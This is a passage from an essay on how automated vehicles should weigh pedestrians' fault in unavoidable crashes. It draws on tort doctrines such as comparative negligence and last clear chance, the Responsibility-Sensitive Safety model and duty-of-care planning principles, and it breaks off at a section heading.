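Geisslinger and colleagues also did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users in their simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so the duty to avoid a collision always fell on the vehicle. The researchers ran the planner with the other three terms in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk. The dissertation reports that total harm to the vehicle's side was 0.51 higher than with the selfish version, on a scale where 1 is the worst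 possible injury to one road user, while harm to others was 0.84 lower. These results support counting other people's risk but provide no evidence about discounting that risk when those people are at fault.

### The discount in the running example

The simplest test uses expected harm alone, without the equality and maximin terms. Staying in lane leads to 0.6 expected deaths, 0.3 for each pedestrian, and swerving leads to 0.4. If both pedestrians have the same r, the vehicle stays in lane when

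(1 − r) × 0.6 < 0.4

which is true once r exceeds 1/3. At an r of 0.3, staying counts as 0.42 deaths and the vehicle swerves. At 0.4, staying counts as 0.36 and the vehicle hits the two pedestrians.

With a discount of r, 1 / (1 − r) deaths among people at fault count the same as one death among people not at fault. The rate is two to one when r is 0.5, ten to one at 0.9, and a hundred to one at 0.99. Choosing r means deciding how many careless people the vehicle may put at mortal risk to protect one careful person from the same risk. Kauppinen's own principles don't set such a rate. He gives the duty to direct risk at liable people precedence over minimising harm. The duty may give way to prevent a catastrophe, but he doesn't specify how many reckless students it would take for the harm to count as a catastrophe.

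Frailty raises the value of r needed for the vehicle to stay in lane. Suppose one of the two pedestrians in the lane has brittle bones and a 0.6 chance of dying if hit. Staying in lane then causes 0.9 expected deaths, so the vehicle stays only if (1 − r) × 0.9 is less than 0.4, which requires r to be above about 0.56. With an r of 0.5, the vehicle would hit two robust pedestrians but would swerve if one of them were frail. A court would combine the eggshell-skull rule with comparative negligence in the same way, assessing the full injury and then deducting the claimant's share of the fault.

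Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) would rule out this adjustment for frailty, which would return the threshold to 1/3. But the Commission's list of prohibited personal features does not include fault, and one of its rules even gives Kauppinen's view some support. The rule forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks to sacrifice people who do not, so it seems to protect a person waiting on the kerb. However, it does not distinguish degrees of fault, and it would protect her just as strongly if the two pedestrians had crossed on a green light.

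The planner's other terms can make the discount unnecessary. Geisslinger set the weights using an online survey that asked participants to choose between distributions of risk. The 247 people whose answers counted were mostly young men in Germany, and their average weights were roughly 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The table applies these weights to the running example before any discount for fault. It includes only the three people at risk, treats their chances of death as the planner's harm values, and sets γ to 1.

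| Term | Weight | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.53 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Equality | 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| Maximin | 0.35 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Weighted total | | 0.235 | 0.243 |

The planner assigns no responsibility to anyone, but it still stays in lane by a narrow margin because the person on the kerb would face greater danger than either pedestrian. If γ is 2, the planner swerves, but then an r of only 0.03 for each pedestrian is enough to make it stay in lane. The result depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with fault. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner partly because its principles can oppose each other. In this example, the Bayes term favours swerving and the other two favour staying.

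The discount also multiplies an estimate of risk, so an error in that estimate can change who gets hit. If the vehicle underestimated each pedestrian's chance of dying at 0.25, the threshold under expected harm would fall from 1/3 to 0.2. *Considering Perspectives* argues that planners make errors of this kind because they assess risk only from the vehicle's viewpoint. When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show a safe gap, but the other driver can't predict the manoeuvre and may react badly. The criticism is only partly fair to the Munich planner, which calculates different injuries for the two sides of a collision but doesn't account for how uncertain other road users are about what the vehicle will do.

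To test how much the viewpoint matters, the researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios with three kinds of planner. One minimised risk as estimated from the vehicle's viewpoint, another minimised risk as estimated from other road users' viewpoints, and a third balanced the two. Compared with the first, the balanced planner raised the risk to the vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The planner that used only other road users' viewpoints did worst overall, because it put the vehicle in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer. These figures are estimates of risk, not counts of injuries, and the simulated road users again did not react to the vehicle. The results still suggest that a designer should settle how to measure the risk to a pedestrian before deciding how much of it to discount.

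### Fault shares as weights

Since nobody has worked out values for r, a designer might take them from negligence law. If a court would award a pedestrian 60 per cent of her loss, the vehicle would give her risk 60 per cent of its normal weight. The table shows the weighted deaths for staying in lane in the running example. The figure for swerving is always 0.4, and the vehicle chooses the option with the lower figure.

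| Each pedestrian's fault share | Pure form | 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of zero means that harm to the pedestrians doesn't count in the decision. Suppose swerving would only graze the person on the kerb, with a 0.01 chance of killing her. Under the pure form, a vehicle facing two pedestrians who are each half at fault would swerve, because their expected deaths, discounted for fault, come to 0.30, far more than 0.01. Under the 50 per cent bar, it would stay in lane. Over a hundred such crashes, it would kill about 60 people to avoid killing one. If there were a parked bicycle on the kerb instead of a person, the vehicle would still hit the pedestrians as long as it gave any weight to property. A bar can be tolerable as a rule for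 refusing compensation, but it is indefensible as a rule for steering.

A less obvious defect of the pure form is that a person's share of fault depends on how everyone else behaved. If the vehicle had been driving carefully, the pedestrians would have no claim and their weight would be zero. If it had been speeding, a court might place half the fault on its operator, and the pedestrians would regain half their weight. The vehicle would therefore protect careless people better when it had itself been careless. To avoid this, a designer must judge the pedestrians' conduct on an absolute scale, which courts have never had to develop. Geisslinger and colleagues intend to do this with r.

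Using percentages as weights also requires more precision than courts need when they divide money. In the running example, the vehicle hits the person on the kerb if r is 0.33 and the two pedestrians if r is 0.34. Any discount creates a cut-off somewhere because the vehicle has to go one way or the other, so the decision rule works like a bar even if the doctrine it came from has none.

Kauppinen's lottery would soften this. If the vehicle stayed in lane with a probability of 4/5, each pedestrian would face a 0.24 chance of dying and the person on the kerb a 0.08 chance, for a total of 0.56 expected deaths. A small error in judging fault would then change everyone's risk slightly instead of moving all of it from one side to the other. Geisslinger rejects randomness because the vehicle would sometimes have to take a path it had calculated to be worse, which the designers would find hard to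 justify afterwards. This objection assumes that the cost function captures everything that matters. If fairness requires the two sides to share a risk that the vehicle can only impose on one of them, a fair draw is not a worse way to choose the path. But the vehicle would have to draw once and keep to the result, since drawing again ten times a second could send it back and forth between the two sides.

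### Proportionality, children and excuses

Comparative negligence reduces a claimant's compensation but never permits anyone to injure the claimant. The German Commission similarly warns that legal judgements made in hindsight about special circumstances "cannot readily be transformed" into programming. Kauppinen can accept both points, because he derives liability to harm from fairness, not tort law. Whether his account can justify a discount depends on how it treats people whose fault is small or only apparent.

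Crossing against a signal is a minor offence, and a 0.3 chance of death is a grossly excessive response to it. A similar principle of proportionality in self-defence forbids killing an attacker who only intends a slap. Kauppinen replies that directing risk at the pedestrians does not punish them. Somebody will be in danger whatever the driver does, so the relevant comparison is between the people who could bear the risk, not between an offence and its penalty. Where they can share the harm, a person with little responsibility should not bear all of it. For example, McMahan imagines a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control towards a pedestrian. If the pedestrian could save herself by diverting the car into a tree, and the driver would lose a leg, Kauppinen thinks she should do so even if she would lose a finger.

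This reply works well when the options are otherwise equal. If the vehicle had to hit either a pedestrian who had crossed illegally or a person on the kerb, and both had the same chance of dying, fault would be a reasonable way to decide. The reply is less convincing when the discount leads to more deaths. In Kauppinen's account, anyone who meets the three conditions is liable, and degrees of responsibility matter only if the driver can divide the harm or draw lots. A driver who can do neither must treat someone who misjudged a gap in the traffic the same as someone who ran out for a bet. That is as harsh as contributory negligence, which most courts have abandoned. A modest r is more proportionate than Kauppinen's principles, because a large enough difference in expected deaths can still outweigh it.

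Kauppinen doesn't discuss small children in detail, but a four-year-old who runs after a ball can't appreciate the risk and so fails the first condition. Suppose one of the pedestrians in the lane is a child like this, with an r of 0, and the other is an adult with an r of 0.5. Staying in lane now counts as 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 deaths, so the vehicle swerves, whereas with two adults it would have stayed. If the adult is the child's father, who ran into the road to pull her back, he isn't responsible either, because he couldn't reasonably have been expected to wait at the kerb. Neither pedestrian should then receive any discount, but a planner that relied on traffic rules would classify both as crossing against the signal, and the vehicle might hit them.

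Exempting children also conflicts with the German Commission's ban on distinctions by age, because the vehicle would discount the risk to adults but not to children. This is a distinction by age even if the reason for it is responsibility and not the value of a young life. If the vehicle instead ignored age, it would discount the risk to children who did nothing blameworthy. To comply with the ban and still protect children, a designer would have to drop the discount for all pedestrians.

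Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that people who seem to be at fault may have an excuse. They cite Kauppinen's distinction between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one who is fleeing for his life. They accept that software will have too little information to get every such case right, but argue that imperfect ethical software is better than none. This is a good reason to include other people's risk in the calculation, since even a rough estimate protects them better than ignoring it. The argument supports discounting that risk for fault less well, because each mistaken discount deprives someone of protection they were entitled to.

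Kauppinen doubts that vehicles will be able to judge responsibility in the near future. He notes that if people have an absolute right not to bear risks that others created, self-driving vehicles would have to stay off the roads until they could make such judgements about as well as humans do. He rejects this conclusion and would accept some unjust injuries if the total number of injuries fell enough. Alternatively, human drivers could take over in places with many pedestrians, which would probably cause more accidents overall but might spare some innocent people. The default against the vehicle's user can be applied without knowing what pedestrians are thinking, but it makes no difference in the running example because nobody inside the vehicle is in danger.

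## Last clear chance: the party who can still prevent the harm

The last clear chance rule depends on who could still have prevented the injury once the danger existed, whereas a fault discount depends on who created the danger. The rule was an exception to contributory negligence, and it let a careless claimant recover in full instead of receiving nothing.

### The donkey in the road

The rule comes from *Davies v. Mann* (1842). Davies tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public highway about eight yards wide. Mann's wagon, pulled by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", while its driver walked some distance behind the horses. The wagon ran over the donkey, which died soon afterwards. A jury awarded Davies 40 shillings.

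Mann asked for a new trial, arguing from *Butterfield v. Forrester*, the dispute about the rider and the pole, that nobody can sue over an accident when both sides were at fault. The judges disagreed, according to the abridged text in Whitney's *Davies v. Mann*, a case brief for an economics course. In their view, a claimant's carelessness barred his claim only if he could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's carelessness by taking ordinary care. Even if the donkey should not have been there, the driver had to go at a pace likely to prevent harm. Otherwise, they said, people could justify driving over "a man lying asleep" in the road.

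That remark is more useful to a vehicle designer than the 40 shillings, because it tells drivers how to drive.

The judges did not announce a general rule about last chances, but later writers read one into the decision, according to Abraham and White in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*. Charles Beach complained in an 1885 treatise that *Davies* practically repudiated contributory negligence, and he urged courts to reject the decision. A year later, the reviewer William Wills stated the rule in something like its usual form, in which the party who last had a clear opportunity to avoid the accident is solely responsible for it.

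### Helpless and inattentive victims

In the standard version, the claimant had carelessly got into danger and could no longer escape by taking reasonable care. The defendant knew or should have known this, and still had the time and means to prevent the injury but carelessly failed to.

American courts disagreed about almost every part of this doctrine. *Last Clear Chance*, Fleming James's 1938 survey of the decisions, found that results depended on whether the victim was helpless or merely inattentive, and on whether the defendant had actually seen the victim.

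| Victim | Defendant saw the danger | Defendant should have seen it but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless | Recovers everywhere | Recovers in most states |
| Inattentive, but able to get clear | Recovers in most states | Recovers in few states |

Courts usually explained these results by saying that the last wrongdoer was the sole legal cause of the accident. That explanation fits a helpless victim, whose mistake is over by the time the defendant makes his, but not a victim who could still step aside. James describes a deaf man who walked towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watched him for a long time and rang the gong, but did not realise he couldn't hear it. The car needed 40 feet to stop, whereas the man could have stopped immediately, so he had the last chance to prevent the accident. Most courts would still have let him recover from the streetcar company.

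James concluded that judges were comparing faults while denying it. Ignoring a danger one can see seems worse than failing to notice one, so the motorman who saw the man had to pay and one who was daydreaming did not. This distinction would be a perverse instruction for a vehicle, because a company could escape it by fitting sensors that miss people.

In another, more sensible qualification, the courts let a driver who sees someone approaching the road assume that the person will take care, until something suggests otherwise. Without this, a vehicle would have to brake for everybody on the pavement. In the running example, the vehicle could at first expect the two pedestrians to wait for the signal, but not once they were walking into the road without looking.

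Some courts would have denied these pedestrians any damages. They treated anyone breaking a traffic ordinance as a wrongdoer for as long as the violation continued, so nobody else could be the last wrongdoer. In one such case, a photographer taking pictures from the middle of a street recovered nothing.

### The bad brake

A defendant's own earlier mistake may be the only reason it had no last chance to prevent the harm, as in the Privy Council's *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915, reported 1916). An electric railway car killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing. According to CaseMine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, the jury found that Sands had not watched properly for oncoming traffic, but also that the car was going too fast and the railway had sent it out with a defective brake. The Privy Council held the railway solely liable.

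The railway could not escape liability by arguing that its car was unable to stop. If it would have had a chance to avoid the harm but for its own negligence, it was treated as having had that chance. James quotes an English textbook's example of a drunk man who drives a cart into another vehicle. The man can't plead that, being asleep at the bottom of the cart, he had no opportunity to avoid the collision.

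Most American courts rejected this reasoning. They asked what the defendant could have done at the critical moment with the speed and equipment it actually had. James showed that this test led to absurd results, in which "the greater the defendant's negligence, the less its liability". A company was liable if its motorman failed to look, but not if the car also had such a bad brake that looking would have made no difference.

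*Loach* gives a better standard for vehicles. Harm should count as avoidable if a properly equipped vehicle travelling at a sensible speed could have avoided it. This standard doesn't help a vehicle choose once an emergency has begun, because the vehicle can't repair its brakes in time. It matters to the company that maintains the brakes, and to engineers who consider switching off an emergency braking function because it produces too many false alarms. They should not be able to plead that harm was unavoidable when their own earlier decisions made it so.

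### Why courts abandoned the rule

James predicted in 1938 that the rule would drift towards comparative negligence. He thought most people already believed in dividing a loss by fault, and that juries did so whatever the judge told them. Outcomes under the official rule often depended on tiny differences in timing. In James's example, a pedestrian lost in thought walks into the path of a streetcar while the motorman is counting fares. In Connecticut, the pedestrian could recover damages if the motorman could still have prevented the accident an instant after the pedestrian crossed the line of the car's overhang, but not if the motorman's last chance to prevent it came an instant before.

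Once courts could divide damages, most of those that considered the question abolished last clear chance. They had needed it mainly to soften contributory negligence, and juries could now take a missed opportunity to prevent the harm into account when they set the fault shares. Keeping the rule could also have produced strange awards in states that bar recovery by claimants whose share of fault is too high. If courts in a state with a 50 per cent bar kept last clear chance only for claimants who would otherwise get nothing, a claimant who was 60 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss could recover all of it, while one who was 40 per cent at fault would recover $60,000. Abraham and White suggest that this possibility may explain why states with a bar abolished the rule too.

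Even without the rule, a driver who could have stopped for a careless pedestrian and didn't is negligent.

Abraham and White also show that American law is inconsistent about how a later mistake affects liability for an earlier one. A patient who carelessly ignores medical advice after a car accident usually can't recover anything for the additional harm, although the driver's negligence helped cause it. This rule, known as avoidable consequences, is the counterpart of last clear chance for cases where the victim missed the final opportunity to prevent harm. Most states still treat it as a complete bar to recovery for the additional harm, even though they abolished last clear chance. In 2022, members of the American Law Institute voted 36 to 33 against a motion to replace the bar with comparative negligence.

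If a doctor's careless treatment makes the injury worse, however, the first driver remains liable for the additional harm. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver is also liable to whoever the driver hits. Abraham and White consider several principles that might reconcile these results and reject them all. For example, they reject the principle that the victim alone should answer for what follows the first injury because the wrong is then complete. The first driver's wrong is just as complete when the doctor makes a mistake, yet the driver is still liable. They expect the inconsistency to last, since appeal courts decide one dispute at a time and the parties have little reason to bring up related doctrines.

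Tort law therefore doesn't give designers a general principle that the last party to act bears all the responsibility. Tesla relied on something like that principle when it argued that McGee was the sole cause of the Key Largo crash, but the trial judge refused to accept it. The doctrines differ mainly on whether the earlier party must also pay part of the damages. They rarely excuse the later party just because someone else was careless first.

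### Rules for drivers, ships and software

Applied to a vehicle, the rule is that another person's fault never excuses failing to avoid a harm that can be avoided safely. This limits when a planner can give less weight to the safety of people at fault. A planner that gave careless pedestrians' safety only a tenth of its normal weight might brake late for them to spare its passengers a jolt. Under the rule, it would have to brake as if they had done nothing wrong, and their fault could matter only when every option exposed somebody to serious harm.

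The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that American states adapt, already contains a rule of this kind. It requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, regardless of the code's other provisions, so a driver with a green light can't simply carry on towards someone crossing illegally. Drivers must also sound the horn when necessary and take proper precautions on seeing a child or an obviously confused or incapacitated person. The duty of care covers any pedestrian, whereas most courts in James's survey gave inattentive victims less protection than helpless ones.

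Two ships that both try to avoid a collision may turn into each other. Under Rule 17 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, when one ship has to keep out of the other's way, the other must therefore hold its course and speed at first. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the first ship is not taking appropriate action. When the ships are so close that the first can't prevent a collision alone, the second must do whatever will best help to avoid one. The first ship's duty continues throughout, so one party's later chance to prevent the harm does not cancel the other's obligation.

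The most detailed version for self-driving vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. Its five common-sense rules cover hitting cars from behind, cutting in recklessly, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents. The fifth requires a vehicle to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

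The basic model defines a safe distance for each pair of vehicles. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

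Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must then stay about 40 metres behind. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these limits, because assuming the worst about everybody would bring traffic to a halt. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as a set of obligations and permissions, under which cars must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively.

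When the distance becomes unsafe, each car must make a "proper response", such as braking at a minimum rate. If all cars always do this, none of them collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that they don't collide along the direction of travel. The guarantee fails if a front car brakes harder than b_max, so it depends on other drivers staying within the assumed limits.

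The fifth rule applies when another car does not respond properly. The vehicle predicts what will happen if that car continues as it is, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, ends in a safe position and meets the vehicle's basic obligations to everybody else. If the vehicle finds such a manoeuvre, it must perform it, no matter who was at fault.

### Two seconds earlier

The running example begins when the vehicle can no longer stop, but it may have had a clear chance to stop shortly before. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, needs half a second to start braking, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The original choice arises when the pedestrians are 10 metres ahead. The table shows what would have happened if the vehicle had responded earlier.

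| When the vehicle responds | Distance to the pedestrians | Result of braking in lane |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds earlier | 37.8 metres | Stops 17.1 metres short |
| 1 second earlier | 23.9 metres | Stops 3.2 metres short |
| Half a second earlier | 16.9 metres | Hits them at 26 km/h |
| When the choice arises | 10 metres | Hits them at 44 km/h |

If the vehicle could detect two seconds earlier that the pedestrians were not going to wait, and could brake safely, the rule required it to brake. Nobody would have been hurt, and there would have been no need to weigh the pedestrians' fault against the danger to the person on the kerb.

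In the third row, the vehicle has already lost its clear chance. James notes that claimants had to prove the defendant could have avoided the harm completely, so the doctrine did not cover a defendant who could only have hit them more gently. A decision rule should not copy that limit, because pedestrians are far more likely to survive an impact at 26 kilometres an hour than one at 44, and braking half a second earlier would not have endangered anyone else. The wording of Rule 17 is better because it requires a ship to do what it can to help avoid a collision, even if its own action may not be enough.

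When only the original two options remain, the doctrine provides no answer, because the vehicle can't avoid hitting the pedestrians without hitting somebody else. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would not require the swerve either, because swerving would cause another accident. If the vehicle had the same basic obligations to the person on the kerb as to another car, the model would forbid the swerve. The vehicle would then stay in lane without anyone having compared 0.6 expected deaths with 0.4.

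Requiring vehicles to protect careless people also affects how those people behave. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that last clear chance makes drivers respond to careless pedestrians but gives pedestrians less reason to be careful.

### Several parties with a chance

The phrase "the last clear chance" implies that only one party has it. In traffic, several parties may have a chance to prevent an accident at the same time, or they may be able to prevent it only by acting together.

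In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent "counterfactually responsible" for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the other agents did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents meet this definition, and there is a responsibility gap when none does.

In one example of diffusion, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do so. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each can blame the other. Two vehicles approaching a junction are in the same position if they collide only when neither brakes. A rule that assigned the duty to whoever had the last chance would fail here. The instruction to avoid harm regardless of other people's fault still works, because it applies to both vehicles and neither may wait for the other.

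Gaps, where no single party could have guaranteed safety, are more troublesome. Jiang and Naumov describe American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival alone, even if they decided in sequence. Similarly, suppose two vehicles are closing on a cyclist from opposite sides, and she will be safe only if both brake. If both carry on, braking by either one alone would not have guaranteed her safety. Because both vehicles could follow the translated rule and still crush her, the rule must also require a vehicle to do its part when others may do theirs.

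Changing the order of decisions sometimes closes a responsibility gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team avoids disqualification only if its one woman, Ann, wears the same colour as at least one of its two men. If all three choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, each man can match her, so responsibility is diffuse. Road designers also set an order when they decide who gives way, but nobody can impose one on vehicles that meet unexpectedly. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking in advance for gaps and for diffusion are problems in classes for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method.

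Their definition also has the weakness that *Loach* corrected. It covers only the actions available in the final moments, just as most American courts considered only the brakes that the streetcar actually had. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision, but the uncle could have by driving on. Under the formal definition, only the uncle was responsible. A court would ask why the lorry was so close, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have required it to keep a safe distance. A larger model that included the lorry driver's earlier choice of distance could give a different answer.

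*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no definition with shares of responsibility. Two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. They collide only if both fail to stop, so braking would have reduced the chance of a collision to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The other 0.88 is the avoidable risk to divide between them.

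The method averages how much each vehicle's failure to brake adds to the risk, first when the other vehicle brakes and then when it doesn't. For the first vehicle, this is

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The second vehicle's share is 0.24. The first vehicle's is larger because it was better able to stop, which fits the idea behind last clear chance. But suppose the second vehicle slid only because its owner had fitted worn tyres. With good tyres, it would have had the same 0.2 chance of failure as the first, and each vehicle's share would have been 0.48. The owner's neglect therefore halves the second vehicle's share and raises the first's to 0.64. This is James's paradox of the bad brake again. To avoid it, the calculation would have to use the stopping ability that each vehicle should have had. Mu and Najib do not offer their shares as a measure of moral responsibility.

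### A chance in name only

Some automated vehicles ask a human to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. If the request comes late, the human becomes the last party in control but has no real chance to prevent the crash.

Suppose the vehicle in the running example sounds an alarm and stops controlling the brakes two seconds before the original choice arises. The person in the driver's seat needs three seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. In that time the vehicle would travel about 42 metres, but the pedestrians are less than 38 metres away, so it hits them at full speed. If the vehicle had braked instead of sounding the alarm, it would have stopped 17 metres short. The person could have stopped in time only if the alarm had sounded at least 3.3 seconds before the choice arose.

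Under last clear chance, the human would not be to blame merely for having had control last, because the chance to prevent the harm had to be a reasonable one. James notes that courts allowed defendants the time that a normal person takes to react to something unexpected. By the same reasoning, the human here had no clear chance and the vehicle did. Under *Loach*, the vehicle's maker could not use the fact that the system had given up the brakes as a defence. The formal definitions give the right answer only if the modeller records that the human's braking comes too late. If the model lists "brake" as an available action that prevents the collision, the human appears responsible.

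Public opinion may make the same mistake as the crude version. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors and neglected how automation had left them unprepared.

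*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Counterparts When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports how participants assigned blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The study doesn't directly measure reactions to a late handover, because the human drivers in these cases had made real mistakes. But if people are lenient towards a machine that shares the fault with a human, they may also overlook that a human had no time to act.

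A vehicle should therefore keep braking while it asks for help, and its duty should end only when the human has had enough time to take over. It is harder to say what the vehicle should do if the human takes control and makes things worse, perhaps by pressing the accelerator as McGee did in Key Largo. Read literally, the translated rule would require the vehicle to overrule the driver and brake for the people ahead if it could do so safely, since the driver's mistake is no excuse for hitting them. But a vehicle that can overrule its driver will sometimes do so by mistake, perhaps when she is accelerating out of the path of a lorry that its sensors have missed.

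## Duty of care and necessity: when the law permits redirecting harm

When a vehicle can no longer brake in time, the only way to spare the people ahead may be to steer at somebody else. The duty of care and the defence of necessity come closer to settling whether a driver may move a danger from one person to another than the eggshell-skull rule, comparative negligence and last clear chance, which leave the question open. A driver owes the duty of care to each road user separately. Necessity is a defence for people who break a law to prevent something worse.

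### Rules in order of priority

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the duty of care and necessity to write requirements for a vehicle's planning software. They regard driving as a social contract made up of the traffic code, court decisions and the duty of care, and argue that a vehicle that meets these legal duties also meets its ethical ones. They find nothing in American traffic codes or appeal decisions that obliges a driver to consider the total harm a crash does to society.

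Their principles come in order of priority:

- **Principle 0:** The vehicle keeps a strict duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one of them to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The vehicle may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, but only if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
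- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, the vehicle obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

Under Principle 1, a vehicle could exceed the speed limit to avoid an oncoming car, but not just to change lanes more quickly. Principle 2B would let it cross into the opposite lane to pass a double-parked van where the code allows drivers to go round an obstruction.

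Courts have supported breaking traffic rules in this way. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it. A California court went further in 1959 and held that drivers must swerve as well as brake if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Neither statement covers a swerve that endangers someone else.

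### Three envelopes around the vehicle

The software surrounds the vehicle with three nested regions, or envelopes, whose size can vary with speed, weather, road surface and the type of road user nearby. The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. Anyone inside it may force the vehicle to brake or steer in a way passengers find unpleasant. The duty of care envelope lies inside it and marks the smallest distance to another road user that still satisfies the vehicle's legal duty. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is the vehicle's outline plus a margin for sensor error.

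D'Amato and colleagues call a person or object an "imminent hazard" if it has entered one of the two inner envelopes or is about to. The planner looks about ten seconds ahead. If it predicts a collision, it searches for a path in four stages:

1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps everyone outside the duty of care envelope.
2. If there is none, it accepts a path that brings the imminent hazard inside that envelope, but nobody else.
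3. If that fails too, it may break the traffic code, provided that it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
4. If no path avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to lessen the impact.

The ban on bringing anyone else inside the envelope applies at every stage.

In two example scenarios, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the vehicle on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for it to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line, misses the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another road user is in the opposite lane, the vehicle stays in its lane, brakes as hard as possible and hits the pedestrian.

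### The cost of involving nobody new

The running example resembles the second scenario. The two pedestrians in the lane are imminent hazards and the person on the kerb is not, so the vehicle stays in lane, even though this results in 0.6 expected deaths instead of 0.4. The principles require this regardless of who is at fault, so the vehicle would also stay in lane if it had run a red light while the pedestrians were crossing lawfully.

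The size of the difference does not matter either, because D'Amato and colleagues define harm as a collision "independent of severity". The table shows variations of the running example, and the vehicle stays in its lane in all of them.

| Situation | Expected deaths if it stays | Expected deaths if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Five people in the lane, each with a 0.9 chance of dying | 4.5 | 0.4 |
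| Swerving would only graze the person on the kerb | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Swerving would pass the person on the kerb too closely, without contact | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row follows from the duty of care envelope extending beyond the vehicle's outline. With any envelope wider than the vehicle itself, the vehicle will sometimes choose a collision over a near miss. D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that too large an envelope could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. They also note that the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably larger than the law requires.

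The principles also forbid the vehicle from intentionally causing one collision to prevent another. Read literally, this rule would stop it from scraping an empty parked car to save a pedestrian.

D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but point out that no software can yet predict the results of a collision several seconds ahead, and that the ban keeps a crash from spreading to people who were not involved. People could also trust that engineers had not weighed one person's worth against another's. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to distrust a comparison as close as 0.6 with 0.4, but not to ignore the difference between 4.5 and 0.4.

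The ban also gives no guidance when everyone at risk is already in imminent danger. If one pedestrian is on the left of the lane and another on the right, and the vehicle can miss only one of them, neither choice endangers anyone new.

### Necessity as a justification

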